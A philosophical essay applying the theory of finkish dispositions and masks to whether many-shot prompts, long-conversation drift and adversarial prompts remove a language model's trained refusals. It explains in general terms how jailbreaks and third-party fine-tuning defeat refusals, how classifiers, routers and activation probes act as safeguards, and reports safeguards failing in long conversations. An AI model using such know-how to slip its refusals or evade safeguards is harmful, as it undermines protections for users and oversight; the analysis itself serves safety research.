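# Can an input remove an AI model's safe behavior? Finkish dispositions, many-shot prompts, conversational drift and adversarial prompts

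## Dispositions, finks and how a language model reads its input

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of event. Fragility is the standard example. A fragile glass tends to break when something hits it, and it has that tendency even while it stands untouched in a cupboard. Philosophers call the event that triggers a disposition (the blow) its stimulus, and the response (the breaking) its manifestation. For a few dispositions, the stimulus destroys the disposition before it can manifest. The philosopher C. B. Martin, who published such cases in 1994, called these dispositions finkish.

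Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, also have something that looks like a disposition. Their developers train them to refuse when a user asks for seriously harmful help, or to redirect the user to something harmless. Yet the same models comply with some inputs that contain a harmful request, so the event that should trigger a refusal seems to take the refusal away. This raises the question of whether safe behavior in language models is finkish. The philosophers who developed the theory of finks wrote about wires, glasses and poisons, and applying their terms to language models goes beyond what they argued.

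### The simple conditional analysis

Dispositions puzzled philosophers because a thing can have one without ever showing it, as when a fragile glass never breaks. The history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) begins with Rudolf Carnap, who proposed a rule for solubility: if someone puts a thing into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule leaves open whether a sugar cube that stays dry is soluble, which is the question we most want answered. Later philosophers, including Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine, therefore tied dispositions to counterfactual conditionals, which are statements about what would happen if something were so.

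The result is the simple conditional analysis, which Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, set out in order to reject it:

x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x would give r if it underwent s.

On this account, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if something struck it. The account claims both that anything with the disposition would give the response and that anything that would give the response has the disposition. Martin described a single machine that raises problems for both claims, though both are plausible and hold up well as rough generalizations.

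### The electro-fink

A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Suppose a dead wire is attached to what Martin called an electro-fink, a device that detects when a conductor touches the wire and makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. If nothing touches the wire at noon, the wire is dead at noon. But current would flow if a conductor touched it then, because the device would make it live. The simple conditional analysis therefore wrongly counts the wire as live at noon.

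Martin's machine can also run on a reverse cycle. The wire starts out live, connected to a generator, and the electro-fink cuts the connection whenever a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live until it is touched, but the simple conditional analysis counts it as dead because no current would flow if a conductor touched it. The reverse cycle is the one that resembles a model losing its safe behavior, because the disposition is present until the stimulus arrives and then disappears before it can take effect. Lewis called a disposition finkish if it would vanish straight away on being put to the test. He also allowed for finkish lacks, as with the wire that starts out dead, where the test supplies the missing disposition.

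A fink is whatever removes or supplies a disposition in this way. Martin's fink is a separate machine, and philosophers dispute whether a thing can contain its own fink, called an intrinsic fink. Martin stipulated that his machine reacts instantaneously, but Lewis pointed out that an ordinary fast circuit-breaker will do if the response in question is a large enough current, for long enough, to electrocute someone. Most responses take time, and a fink only has to act before the response is complete. *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird 2004) gives the example of a poison, which has to interact with the body's metabolism before it makes anyone ill. Similarly, a nuclear pile melts down only after the chain reaction has generated enough heat.

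In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek rejects Martin's conclusion. He agrees that the wire on the reverse cycle is live, but denies that it is disposed to conduct when a conductor touches it. In his view, a thing's dispositions depend partly on its surroundings, and this wire's surroundings include the electro-fink. He thinks the mistake is to translate the everyday word "live" into the philosophers' formula. Someone who applied this view to language models would hesitate to say that a model is disposed to refuse a request when its actual circumstances guarantee that it won't.

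### Causal bases and masks

When a glass breaks under a blow, the blow is only part of the cause. Some property of the glass, presumably its molecular structure, also contributed, since a steel cup would have survived. Lewis used the term "causal basis" of a disposition for the property that would join with the stimulus (the blow) to cause the manifestation (the breaking). Different fragile things, such as a china cup and a sheet of ice, may have different causal bases for their fragility.

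A fink removes a disposition's causal basis, or supplies one, in time to change the response. In his revised analysis, Lewis therefore asks what the thing would do if it underwent the stimulus and kept the basis long enough.

A disposition can also fail to show itself while its causal basis stays the same. If a fragile glass wrapped in packing material falls off a table, the packing interrupts the process that normally leads from a blow to a break. The glass doesn't break, but its molecular structure is unchanged, and most people would say that it is still fragile. Mark Johnston described this as masking, and Alexander Bird, who arrived at similar cases, speaks of antidotes. A medical antidote is another example, since it can change the body of the person who swallowed the poison without changing the poison.

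Bird explains the difference by saying that a manifestation requires both a causal basis in the object and further conditions, mostly in its environment, that allow the basis to work. A fink removes the basis, whereas a mask interferes with the conditions. A fink has to act after the stimulus and before the manifestation would have occurred, but a mask may have been in place for years, like the packing around a glass in an attic.

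An onlooker may be unable to tell a fink from a mask, because in both cases something hits the glass and the glass stays whole. The two can be hard to tell apart even with a fair idea of the mechanism. Bird's example is an irascible man who believes that anger is a sin. If he feels a provocation coming on and takes a fast-acting drug that makes him placid, the drug is a fink, because it changes the physiology that made him irascible. If he just stops himself from responding angrily, he is as irascible as ever and has only masked it. Ordinary self-control falls somewhere between, and Bird doesn't claim to know where. Lewis suspected that masks might be only a matter of how we describe dispositions, because we could always include the antidote in the description and say that a poison is disposed to kill anyone who takes it without its antidote.

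### How a language model produces text

A language model reads text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word, and predicts what comes next. How it processes them depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training. A large model has many billions of them. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers that each revise it. These temporary values are called activations. The model computes new activations for each token, but its weights stay the same.

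In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe how a language model processes text. The model applies the same weights once per token, so a text of 11 tokens takes 11 passes. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second component combines and enriches it. For example, when the model continues the words "Michael Jordan plays", attention carries information from *Michael* to the position of *Jordan*. The layers combine the two into a representation of the athlete, which brings up the association with basketball stored in the weights. The model keeps the values it computes for each token so that later tokens can draw on them. For Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate links feeding into the prediction made at the 101st token.

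At the end of each pass, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Although the model produces one token at a time, its activations can carry something like a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it", a representation of the word "rabbit" was active before the model had written any of the new line. The same weights process the user's words and the model's own, so reading and writing are mechanically almost the same.

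The context is all the text that the model is working from at a given moment. Anthropic, which develops Claude, compares it to a working memory, separate from the text the model trained on, and counts the response in progress as part of it. According to Anthropic's *context windows*, each message and each reply adds to the context, and earlier turns remain there in full. A user who types something into a chatbot therefore changes the context, and through it the activations, without changing the weights. Changing the weights takes further training, usually called fine-tuning. The context can still have large effects. If it contains worked examples of a task, the model will often continue in the same manner, a change in behavior that researchers call in-context learning.

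### Refusal as a trained response

A model that has only learned to predict text has no particular tendency to refuse anything. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers turn such a model into a chatbot. In pre-training, the model learns to continue books, articles, computer code and web pages. Developers can then lay out its input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and have the model write the Assistant's part. In post-training, they adjust the weights to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. After post-training, when the context contains a request for seriously harmful help, the probable continuation is a refusal or a redirection.

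In the vocabulary of dispositions, the stimulus is a request for seriously harmful help and the manifestation is the model's refusal or redirection. Both descriptions are imprecise, but so are those used for fragility. The *Dispositions* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether twisting counts as a stimulus for fragility and splintering as a manifestation, and philosophers use the concept without firm answers.

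Because the software draws each token according to probabilities, a model may refuse a request many times and then comply once. Hájek discusses a glass with a 90 percent chance of breaking when struck. The glass is fragile even if it survives a particular blow. By the same reasoning, which Hájek does not himself apply to models, a single harmful answer is weak evidence that a model has lost its disposition to refuse. Experimenters therefore report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully under a given kind of prompt. A rise in this rate from 1 percent to 60 percent needs an explanation even if a single harmful reply does not.

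The model's own refusals are only one layer of protection. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes how developers combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in later monitoring, so that if one fails, others may still work. A separate filter that blocks a harmful reply after the model has written it may keep the public safe, but it does not change the model's disposition, just as packing a glass does not make it less fragile.

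### What a new conversation resets

Starting a new conversation clears the context, except for any standing instructions that the developer places at the top of every conversation. It also clears the activations that depended on the old text and the values stored for its tokens, but the weights don't change. If a model answers a harmful request at the end of a long exchange and a user repeats the request in a new conversation, the same weights process it without the earlier text.

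Some products carry text from one conversation to the next. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, keeps notes from earlier sessions, and according to Anthropic it loads up to the first 200 lines of them into the context of a new one. The model reads these notes as input, and its weights don't change. Within a single conversation, the activations can be rebuilt almost exactly from the weights and the transcript. When a conversation moves from one server to another, Beckmann and Butlin explain, the usual practice is to run the transcript through the same weights again.

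### What has the disposition?

When a glass breaks, it is clear which object is fragile, but with a language model, at least three things could be the bearer of the disposition, meaning the thing that has it.

One is the trained weights, which are common to all of the model's conversations. Another is the running conversation, which consists of the weights processing one particular context and the resulting activations. Philosophers who ask what, if anything, in a language model might have a mind have mostly leaned toward the running conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users are talking to a virtual entity bound to a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware that runs it.

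The remaining candidate is the character that the model plays. Marks and colleagues compare a language model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story, and they insist that the two are very different kinds of thing. Experiments support the idea that a model has a repertoire of characters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) prompted three models to play 275 roles, from editor to jester, and used the resulting activations to locate the default Assistant among them. Beckmann and Butlin take such characters seriously as candidates for minds, partly because a conversation can change so abruptly that a new participant seems to have joined.

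The list comes from work on minds and identities, but it is useful here because whether a prompt has removed a disposition can depend on what bears the disposition. When a prompt leads a model to comply with a request it normally refuses, the weights don't change. If the weights are the bearer, and the causal basis of refusal lies entirely in them, the prompt has removed nothing. If the bearer is the running conversation, the prompt has changed its activations and may have removed the basis of refusal. If the bearer is the Assistant, the model may have stopped playing that character and taken up another, in which case it is unclear whether the Assistant has lost anything.

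These possibilities arise with three kinds of input. A many-shot prompt places many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests ahead of the real request. In a long conversation, a model's behavior may drift gradually from its default until the model answers a request it would have refused at the start. An adversarial prompt is a single message designed to make a model comply when it would otherwise refuse. In each case an observer sees a harmful request and no refusal, just as an observer of Martin's wire sees a touch and no current. It is an open question whether the input has removed the causal basis of refusal, as the electro-fink cuts the wire off from its generator, or has only kept that basis from producing a refusal, as the packing keeps the glass from breaking.

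## How a true fink differs from a later outside intervention

A model's safe behavior can change when its developers retrain it, when another company fine-tunes it, or when a separate program blocks its replies or hands the conversation to a different model. Few of these changes resemble Martin's electro-fink, which acts because a conductor touches the wire, and does so before current can flow into the conductor. Lewis's distinctions help sort these cases, though he drew them to defend Martin's example against people who doubted that anything could be finkish.

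### The dilemma about timing

In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis imagines a critic who wants to keep the simple conditional analysis and asks how quickly the disposition disappears. Suppose a blow removes a glass's fragility a moment after it lands. The glass is still fragile during that moment, so presumably it breaks, and the simple conditional analysis gives the right answer. Now suppose the fragility disappears at the instant of the blow. The effect would then follow its cause with no delay, which is not how causes normally work. The critic can fairly reply that nobody's intuitions about such a far-fetched case carry much weight.

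One solution is to suppose that an earlier event, which Lewis calls a precursor, causes both the blow and the loss of fragility, so that the glass is already sturdy when the blow lands. But Lewis thinks the critic can reply that when we ask what would happen if something struck the glass at noon, we normally keep everything before noon as it actually was and add only the blow. We therefore leave out the precursor and the loss of fragility, so the imagined glass would break.

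Lewis himself answers that some dispositions need time to produce a response. The stimulus starts a process, such as a build-up of electric charge, tiny cracks or vexation, and the response comes only when that process is complete. If the disposition disappears part-way through, the process stops and the response never comes. In his circuit-breaker example, some current flows, but not for long enough to electrocute anyone. Lewis adds that the disposition to begin the process is not finkish, because the process does begin.

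A refusal is a process, since a language model writes its reply one token at a time. A model might open with an apology and then answer the harmful request. It would then manifest a disposition to start refusing, but not a disposition to refuse. Anyone who claims that a model's disposition to refuse is finkish therefore has to say whether they mean the start of a refusal or the complete reply. The complete reply is the natural choice, because an apology doesn't prevent harm if harmful instructions follow it.

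### The sorcerer and his glass

Lewis also considers a critic who accepts the timing but objects to the description. The critic says that if a blow would make a glass lose its fragility, the glass has a compound disposition. It has something like a disposition to break, but this is part of a second disposition, to lose the first when struck, and it is a mistake to consider the first alone. Lewis disagrees, but he doesn't need to refute the critic, because he has a case in which the glass has no second disposition.

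A sorcerer takes a liking to a fragile glass, an exact duplicate of the others from the same production line. He does nothing to it but watch, ready to cast a spell if anything strikes it. The spell would immediately make the glass sturdy and interrupt the process of breaking.

Lewis relies on the principle that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that exact duplicates subject to the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. An unprotected duplicate from the same production line is disposed to break when struck and is not disposed to lose its fragility when struck, so the same is true of the sorcerer's glass. The disposition that protects the glass belongs to the sorcerer. Lewis thinks that Martin's refutation also works when an object contains its own fink, but the sorcerer is his safer case because he is outside the glass.

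Hájek treats this glass as he treats Martin's wire. He thinks the glass is fragile but is disposed to turn into a sturdy glass when struck, not to break, because it is receptive to the sorcerer's spells in a way that other glasses might not be. He also rejects the principle that exact duplicates have the same dispositions, because a match in his kitchen is disposed to light but a duplicate in a vacuum is not.

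Lewis has some trouble keeping to the principle himself. He prefers to say that a glass in packing material is disposed to break if struck *without the packing*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this invites the conclusion that the packed glass is not disposed to break when simply struck, although an unpacked duplicate plainly is. These are difficulties for Lewis's view of what the glass is like before the blow, but they don't affect the order of events. Everyone accepts that the blow comes, the sorcerer acts because of it, and the glass changes before it can break.

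### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis replaced the simple conditional analysis with one that allows for finks. In slightly simplified wording, x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if:

- x has some intrinsic property B at t; and
- for some later time t′, if x underwent s at t and kept B until t′, then s and x's having B would together cause r, and B would be the whole of x's own contribution to that cause.

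B is the causal basis, which x must already have at t. The analysis therefore correctly classifies Martin's dead wire as dead, even though the electro-fink would supply a basis as soon as a conductor touched the wire.

The causal basis B must also be intrinsic. Lewis explains why with the example of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother who is neither a weakling nor a pacifist. If having such a brother could count as a causal basis, we would have to say that Willie's own disposition makes him dangerous. Lewis wants to say instead that the disposition belongs to the brother.

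The condition that x keeps B deals with finks. If something struck a finkishly fragile glass, the glass would lose B and wouldn't break. It can also be true that if something struck the glass and it kept B, it would break. The second statement describes a more remote possibility than the first, but Lewis sees no reason why we can't consider it. The time t′ isn't fixed, but it must leave B long enough to take effect.

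The remaining conditions exclude properties with the wrong connection to the response. A glass keeps its color while it breaks, but the color doesn't help cause the breaking. Lewis also mentions the contrived property of *either not having been struck or breaking*. A struck glass that keeps this property must break, but only as a matter of logic. Requiring B to be the whole of x's contribution addresses a problem that Martin raised. Suppose a glass needs two properties to break, but it has only one and would gain the other only when struck. The property it already has would help cause the breaking, but it seems wrong to call the glass fragile.

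### Cause, timing and location

Lewis's examples separate three easily confused questions about changes in the causal basis of a disposition, though he offers no checklist for finkishness.

1. Did the stimulus cause the change?
2. Did the change come before the response was complete?
3. Does the thing that made the change lie inside or outside the object?

Something is a fink only if the stimulus for a disposition causes it to change that disposition, and the change happens before the response would occur. It doesn't matter where the fink is located. The sorcerer is a fink even though he is outside his glass.

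In *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, Schlosser argues that a glass's fragility is finkish because whether the glass keeps its causal basis depends on whether something strikes it. He also considers a glass that would lose its basis at the moment of the blow by coincidence. Lewis's analysis and Schlosser's revision of it both count this glass as fragile beforehand, but the case doesn't fit Lewis's description of a finkish disposition because the blow doesn't remove the fragility. For example, if a factory has scheduled a toughening treatment for noon and someone happens to drop the glass at noon, the treatment would have gone ahead anyway.

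The timing matters because a stimulus often destroys a disposition's causal basis even in ordinary cases. Schlosser points out that when a glass breaks, the breaking is both the response and the destruction of the basis. This isn't finkish, because the glass loses its fragility only by manifesting it.

A change can also come too early to make a disposition finkish. If someone toughened a glass yesterday and a hammer strikes it today, the glass survives, but its fragility was not finkish. The glass had stopped being fragile before the blow, and the hammer did not cause the toughening.

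All three questions apply only if something has changed the basis, and an unexpected response doesn't prove that it has. A mask can produce one without changing the basis. Hájek describes another possibility, a fragile glass with a small strong spot. If a blow lands on that spot, the glass survives but is as fragile as before. Similarly, a harmful request in unusual wording might get past a model because the model's tendency to refuse requests worded that way was always weak.

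### What counts as the stimulus

Whether the stimulus caused a change depends on what we count as the stimulus. This hardly matters with a glass, because a blow is short and simple. But a prompt can run to many pages, and the part that undermines a refusal may come well before the part that asks for something harmful.

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that some text really does remove the causal basis of refusal, and that a prompt begins with this altering text and ends with a harmful request. Events would then unfold like this:

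| Moment | What happens | Basis of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model begins to read the prompt | Present |
| 2 | It reads the altering text | Disappears |
| 3 | It reads the harmful request | Already gone |
| 4 | It writes a reply and complies | Still gone |

If the stimulus is the harmful request at moment 3, the disposition to refuse was not finkish. The basis was already gone when the request arrived, so the model is like the glass that someone toughened yesterday. The user who wrote the prompt might object that its two parts belong together, because the altering text is there only to prepare for the request. The user's plan is then a precursor in Lewis's sense, a common cause of the change and the stimulus. But Lewis accepted that his critic could answer such cases, so they are poor examples of finkishness.

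If the stimulus is instead the whole prompt, the model has the basis at moment 1, when the stimulus begins, and part of the stimulus removes it before the model starts to reply. The disposition to refuse prompts of this kind is then finkish, provided that the model would have refused if it had kept the basis throughout.

The reformed analysis requires that the basis be present when the stimulus begins, and that it would have produced the response if it had lasted. The process leading to the response need not have started. So it doesn't matter that no refusal was under way at moment 2, whereas current was already flowing through Lewis's wire when the breaker cut it off.

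On the narrow reading, a model's disposition to refuse is finkish only if the harmful request itself causes the model to lose that disposition. Suppose the harmful request comes first and the altering text follows it in the same message. The change then happens after the request and before the reply, as the narrow reading requires, but the disposition isn't finkish because the request didn't cause the change.

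Hájek would include a thing's surroundings in the stimulus, which gives a third description. If we treat the earlier text as the surroundings of the request, there is no finkish disposition. He doesn't apply the idea to language models, but it matches how some safeguards work. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's automated checks review everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so content that the user never typed can trigger them.

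The narrow and wide readings are both legitimate because they concern different dispositions. The narrow reading concerns a disposition to refuse a harmful request when it arrives, and the wide reading concerns a disposition to refuse a prompt that contains such a request. The wide reading suits a single message, which the model reads to the end before answering. It suits a long conversation less well, because the model has already given many replies before the harmful request appears, and calling several hours of talk one stimulus is a stretch. But on the narrow reading, text that comes before the request could never count as a fink, which settles the question before anyone has looked inside a model. A claim that a prompt "finkishly" removes safe behavior is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the stimulus.

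### Retraining, fine-tuning, filters and routers

Developers' own publications provide examples of most of the ways in which a model's responses to harmful requests can change.

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can fail in long conversations. When a user first mentions suicidal intent, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. Two months later, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that OpenAI had trained its default model further. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated tests rated 91 percent of the new model's responses as compliant with the company's standards, up from 77 percent for the previous version.

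The earlier failures were presumably among the causes of this retraining, since OpenAI set out to fix them. But the bad replies were complete long before the new training began, so the change came too late to count as a fink. If OpenAI could watch each conversation and adjust the weights between a request and the reply, its engineers would be in the sorcerer's position, even though they were outside the model.

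Fine-tuning by a third party fails to qualify as a true fink for a different reason. It changes the model before a user sends a harmful request, so the request doesn't trigger the change. In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes how the company trained the model further to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship, then used over 1,000 examples to measure how often it still evaded sensitive topics. Those evasions concerned politics rather than seriously harmful requests, but the same method can also remove a model's refusals of harmful requests. In the *gpt-oss model card*, published with its own release of model weights in August 2025, OpenAI warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals, and that it would have no means of revoking access.

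Filters have the right cause and timing for a fink. OpenAI says its system automatically blocks a reply when its classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) identify it as going against the model's safety training. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes classifiers that can stop a reply before it begins or partway through. Either way, the software that called the model receives a response labeled "refusal", even if the model was in the middle of complying. But a filter leaves the model's own disposition unchanged, just as Willie's big brother leaves Willie's unchanged.

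Some filters read the model's activations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that does this for Claude using little compute, and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes this two-stage design in more detail. It is hard to say whether such a probe is inside or outside the model, but it isn't a fink either way because it only reads the activations.

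Routers are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5 about certain areas of biology, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in that field. If Fable 5's weights bear the disposition, the router leaves them unchanged, as if someone had swapped the glass for a steel cup before the hammer fell. If the running conversation bears the disposition, the router replaces the weights that process the conversation, and does so because of the request and before the reply is complete. Sometimes the switch happens mid-reply, and the second model continues from the text the first had written.

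Lewis describes a similar case, in which a glass would lose one basis for its fragility when struck and gain another at the same moment. The glass would break, but not because of the fragility it had before. Likewise, if a conversation passes from one model to another, it might end in a refusal that was not caused by the first model's disposition to refuse.

After a flagged request causes a switch to the second model, Anthropic's API can send later requests in the same conversation straight to that model for about an hour. A second harmful request, sent ten minutes after the first, plays no part in causing the switch because it has already happened. So the router is not a fink for the second request, even if we count it as one for the first.

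The last kind of change, in which reading the input alters the model's state, is the one relevant to many-shot prompts, long conversations and adversarial prompts. OpenAI writes that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows, which is an example of the behavior but not of any particular mechanism. Any change must be in the context and the activations, though the phrase could suggest that the weights wear away.

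In the table, "in time" means after the request arrives and before the reply is complete.

| Intervention | Example | Did the request cause it? | Was it in time? | Inside or outside? | Is it a fink? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining after a reported failure | OpenAI, October 2025 | Indirectly, through earlier failures | No, too late | Outside | No |
| Fine-tuning by a third party | Perplexity, February 2025 | No | No, too early | Outside | No |
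| Filter that blocks outputs | OpenAI, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Outside | No, because the model's basis is unchanged |
| Router that switches models | Anthropic, August 2026 | Yes for the request that sets it off, no for later ones | Yes for the request that sets it off | Outside | Only if the bearer is the conversation |
| Input that alters the model's state | OpenAI, August 2025 | Only if the stimulus includes the altering text | Before the reply, but often before the request too | The text comes from outside, but the model's own processing makes the change | Possibly, if it removes the basis |

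Retraining, filters and routers usually make harmful replies less likely, so they are closer to the electro-fink that makes a dead wire live than to the one that makes a live wire dead. The three questions apply the same way in both directions.

### The retention test

We can only imagine a glass meeting Lewis's condition that x keeps its causal basis B, but experimenters can make a language model meet it by reading and overwriting its activations while it runs. In a retention test, they hold the suspected causal basis in place while the stimulus acts, to see whether the response returns.

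The experimenter first looks for a property that might be the basis of refusal, such as a pattern of activations that is present when the model refuses and absent when an altering prompt has led it to comply. The experimenter then runs the altering prompt again while holding the pattern at the level it would have had without the altering text. If the model now refuses, that is evidence that the prompt worked by removing the pattern.

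The main pitfall is that an edit may force a refusal instead of preserving the basis of one. An edit that makes the model refuse every request will also make it refuse the harmful one, so the experiment will look like a success even if the pattern had nothing to do with the model's original refusals. Lewis discusses a similar case. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish breaks, but this is poor evidence that it was fragile.

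Experimenters therefore also need to test harmless requests. On Lewis's analysis, the stimulus and the basis must together cause the response. If the edited model also refuses to give a bread recipe, the edit is producing refusals without the stimulus. If it answers harmless requests and refuses only harmful ones, the edit is more plausibly restoring what the altering prompt removed.

Developers face a similar problem with their filters. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology. The classifier would have looked good in a test with only dangerous questions, because its drawback was that it also blocked harmless ones, such as questions about lab results. A later update cut the number of biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 percent. An earlier set of classifiers also made Claude more likely to refuse harmless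 questions, which Anthropic counted as a drawback. Classifiers are separate programs, not edits to a model's activations, but both can look good in a test that contains no harmless questions.

An experimenter can also hold too much fixed. Lewis considered a simpler analysis on which a glass is fragile if it would break when struck while its intrinsic character stayed the same. He rejected it because a glass whose intrinsic character stayed the same couldn't bend, compress or vibrate, and so couldn't break. Similarly, if an experimenter froze all of a model's activations at their values from before the prompt, the model couldn't process the harmful request, and its reply would be no evidence about its disposition to refuse. Holding the refusal itself fixed, for instance by fixing the opening words of the reply, is just as unhelpful. This is similar to holding fixed Lewis's property of either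 not having been struck or breaking, which guarantees that a struck glass breaks but doesn't explain why.

The test also has to measure refusal rates, since one refusal under the edit could be luck. Hájek objects that chance is a problem for Lewis's analysis too, because when a fragile glass happens to survive a blow, nothing has caused it to break. A useful test compares the model's refusal rates on many harmful and many harmless requests, with and without the edit.

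Even a clean result leaves some doubt, because the edit might supply a substitute basis that happens to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, like the replacement fragility in Lewis's glass. This is less likely if the experimenter restores the pattern only to its normal level.

If the refusals don't return, the result is harder to interpret, because the experimenter may have held the wrong property in place, or the prompt may have masked the disposition without removing anything. Schlosser gives the example of a sorcerer who responds to a blow by covering the glass with a protective coating. The glass keeps its causal basis and still doesn't break, so holding the basis in place would make no difference.

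## The view that the input removes the basis of safe behavior

A language model may refuse a harmful request sent by itself but answer the same request at the end of a long prompt. The most direct explanation is that something in the prompt removed whatever would have made the model refuse. On this view, the model really is disposed to refuse, but it loses that disposition while reading the input that should have led to a refusal.

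No philosopher appears to have defended this view in print or applied the idea of finks to language models. The closest discussions are about other kinds of dispositions. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that safety training reinforces "shallow behavioral dispositions" without giving models the capacity to reason about conflicting norms. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, draws on Aristotle to argue that approved outputs don't establish alignment, which requires dispositions that stay stable under disturbance and changing incentives. But a disposition can be shallow or short-lived without being finkish, so the case for finks in language models has to start from Lewis's analysis.

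### The argument

If we apply that analysis to a model whose prompt contains altering text, we get an argument with five premises:

1. Refusal depends on an internal condition, which joins with a harmful request to cause the refusal.
2. Before the input arrives, the model is already in this condition, or is set to enter it when a harmful request comes.
3. Reading the altering text ends the condition.
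4. The condition ends before the model has formed its answer.
5. If the condition had lasted while the model read the same input, the model would have refused.

If all five are true, the model had a causal basis for refusing, and the input removed it in time to prevent the refusal. The disposition was therefore finkish, provided the stimulus is the whole prompt and not just the harmful request within it.

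The evidence for the premises is uneven. To support the claim that refusal depends on an internal condition, Zare cites experiments in which researchers found representations of refusal and other abstract properties inside models and changed the models' behavior by manipulating these representations.

The claim that the condition exists beforehand is easier to check with a model than with a glass. Nobody can both strike a glass and leave it alone, but an experimenter can make two exact copies of a conversation, like Lewis's duplicate glasses from one production line, and send a plain harmful request to the first and the altering text to the second. If the first copy almost always refuses, the model was disposed to refuse such requests when the conversation was copied.

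Some evidence also suggests that the input changes the model before it answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* that the internal representation of a harmful request moves away from the region associated with refusal as more harmful examples precede it. They measured this at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its reply.

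The hardest claim to support is that the model would have refused if it had kept the condition. Chen and colleagues restored refusals by adding an example of a refused request to the end of the prompt. This doesn't test the claim, because it changes the input instead of holding the original condition in place.

### What the condition could be

One candidate for the basis is the state in which a conversation starts. A chatbot normally begins in the role of the Assistant, and the activations that go with this role might make it likely to refuse a harmful request. If the altering text moves the conversation into a different state, it removes the basis.

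However, some patterns that accompany refusal can't be the basis. Lewis requires a thing to have its basis when the stimulus arrives. A pattern that appears only after the model has read a harmful request is part of the process that leads to the response, like the tiny cracks that spread through a glass after a blow. The shift in how a model represents a harmful request is such a pattern. It suggests that something earlier has changed, but it doesn't show what.

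The other candidate is a working link between recognizing harm and refusing. A smoke alarm with a charged battery is ready to sound before there is any smoke, and a conversation might be ready to produce a refusal before it contains anything harmful. Altering text could stop the model from recognizing the request as harmful, or it could stop that recognition from leading to a refusal. If the link exists before the request, it meets Lewis's requirement about timing and explains what it means for a model to be "set to enter" a condition.

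"A working link from harm to refusal" may be just another name for the disposition to refuse. To be the causal basis of that disposition, the link must be something experimenters can identify independently of it, such as particular activations that later layers use to produce a refusal.

Lewis also allows an absence to be part of a causal basis, since even people who deny that absences are causes agree that they make a difference to what happens. A defender of the fink view might therefore propose that the basis of refusal is just the absence of altering text from the context, so that any prompt with such text removes the basis by definition. But then it would make no sense to ask what the model would do if it read the text and kept the basis, because no conversation can both contain the text and lack it. For that question to make sense, the basis has to be something that could in principle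 remain after the model reads the text.

### Why the conversation is the bearer

Lewis requires a causal basis to be intrinsic to the thing that has the disposition. The same weights can run many conversations at once, with different activations in each, so each set of activations is intrinsic to its own running conversation and not to the weights. Anyone who thinks that an input removes the basis of refusal must therefore attribute the disposition to the conversation, or to something else that includes its activations.

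Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, instead identify a language model with its weights and architecture. They treat the prompt as a background condition, like the lighting in a room where someone is trying to spot forged vases. On their view, a prompt that gets past a model's safety training changes the conditions but not the model's capabilities.

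This is convincing for capabilities, since a model that writes harmful instructions was presumably able to write them all along. Whether a particular conversation is disposed to refuse is a different question. Harding and Sharadin also regard the model's boundary as largely conventional, and suggest counting as part of the model whatever stays fixed across all evaluations of it. By the same reasoning, someone testing how a model responds to different next messages in one long conversation could count the earlier text as part of what they are testing.

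The disposition to behave safely could also belong to the Assistant, because according to Anthropic, this is the character people mainly interact with when they use an AI assistant. If a prompt leads the model to play a different character, a defender of the fink view can say that playing the Assistant is a state of the conversation and that the prompt ended it.

The weights still have a part in this account, as an example in Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* helps to explain. Lewis supposes that he and a certain disc are disposed to produce a sensation of yellow in him when they come together, but that coming together would change him, and not the disc, in a way that prevents the sensation. His disposition to respond to the disc is finkish. The disc's disposition to influence him isn't, but the conditions for it to manifest never arise, because it is a disposition to influence him as he would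 be if he hadn't changed.

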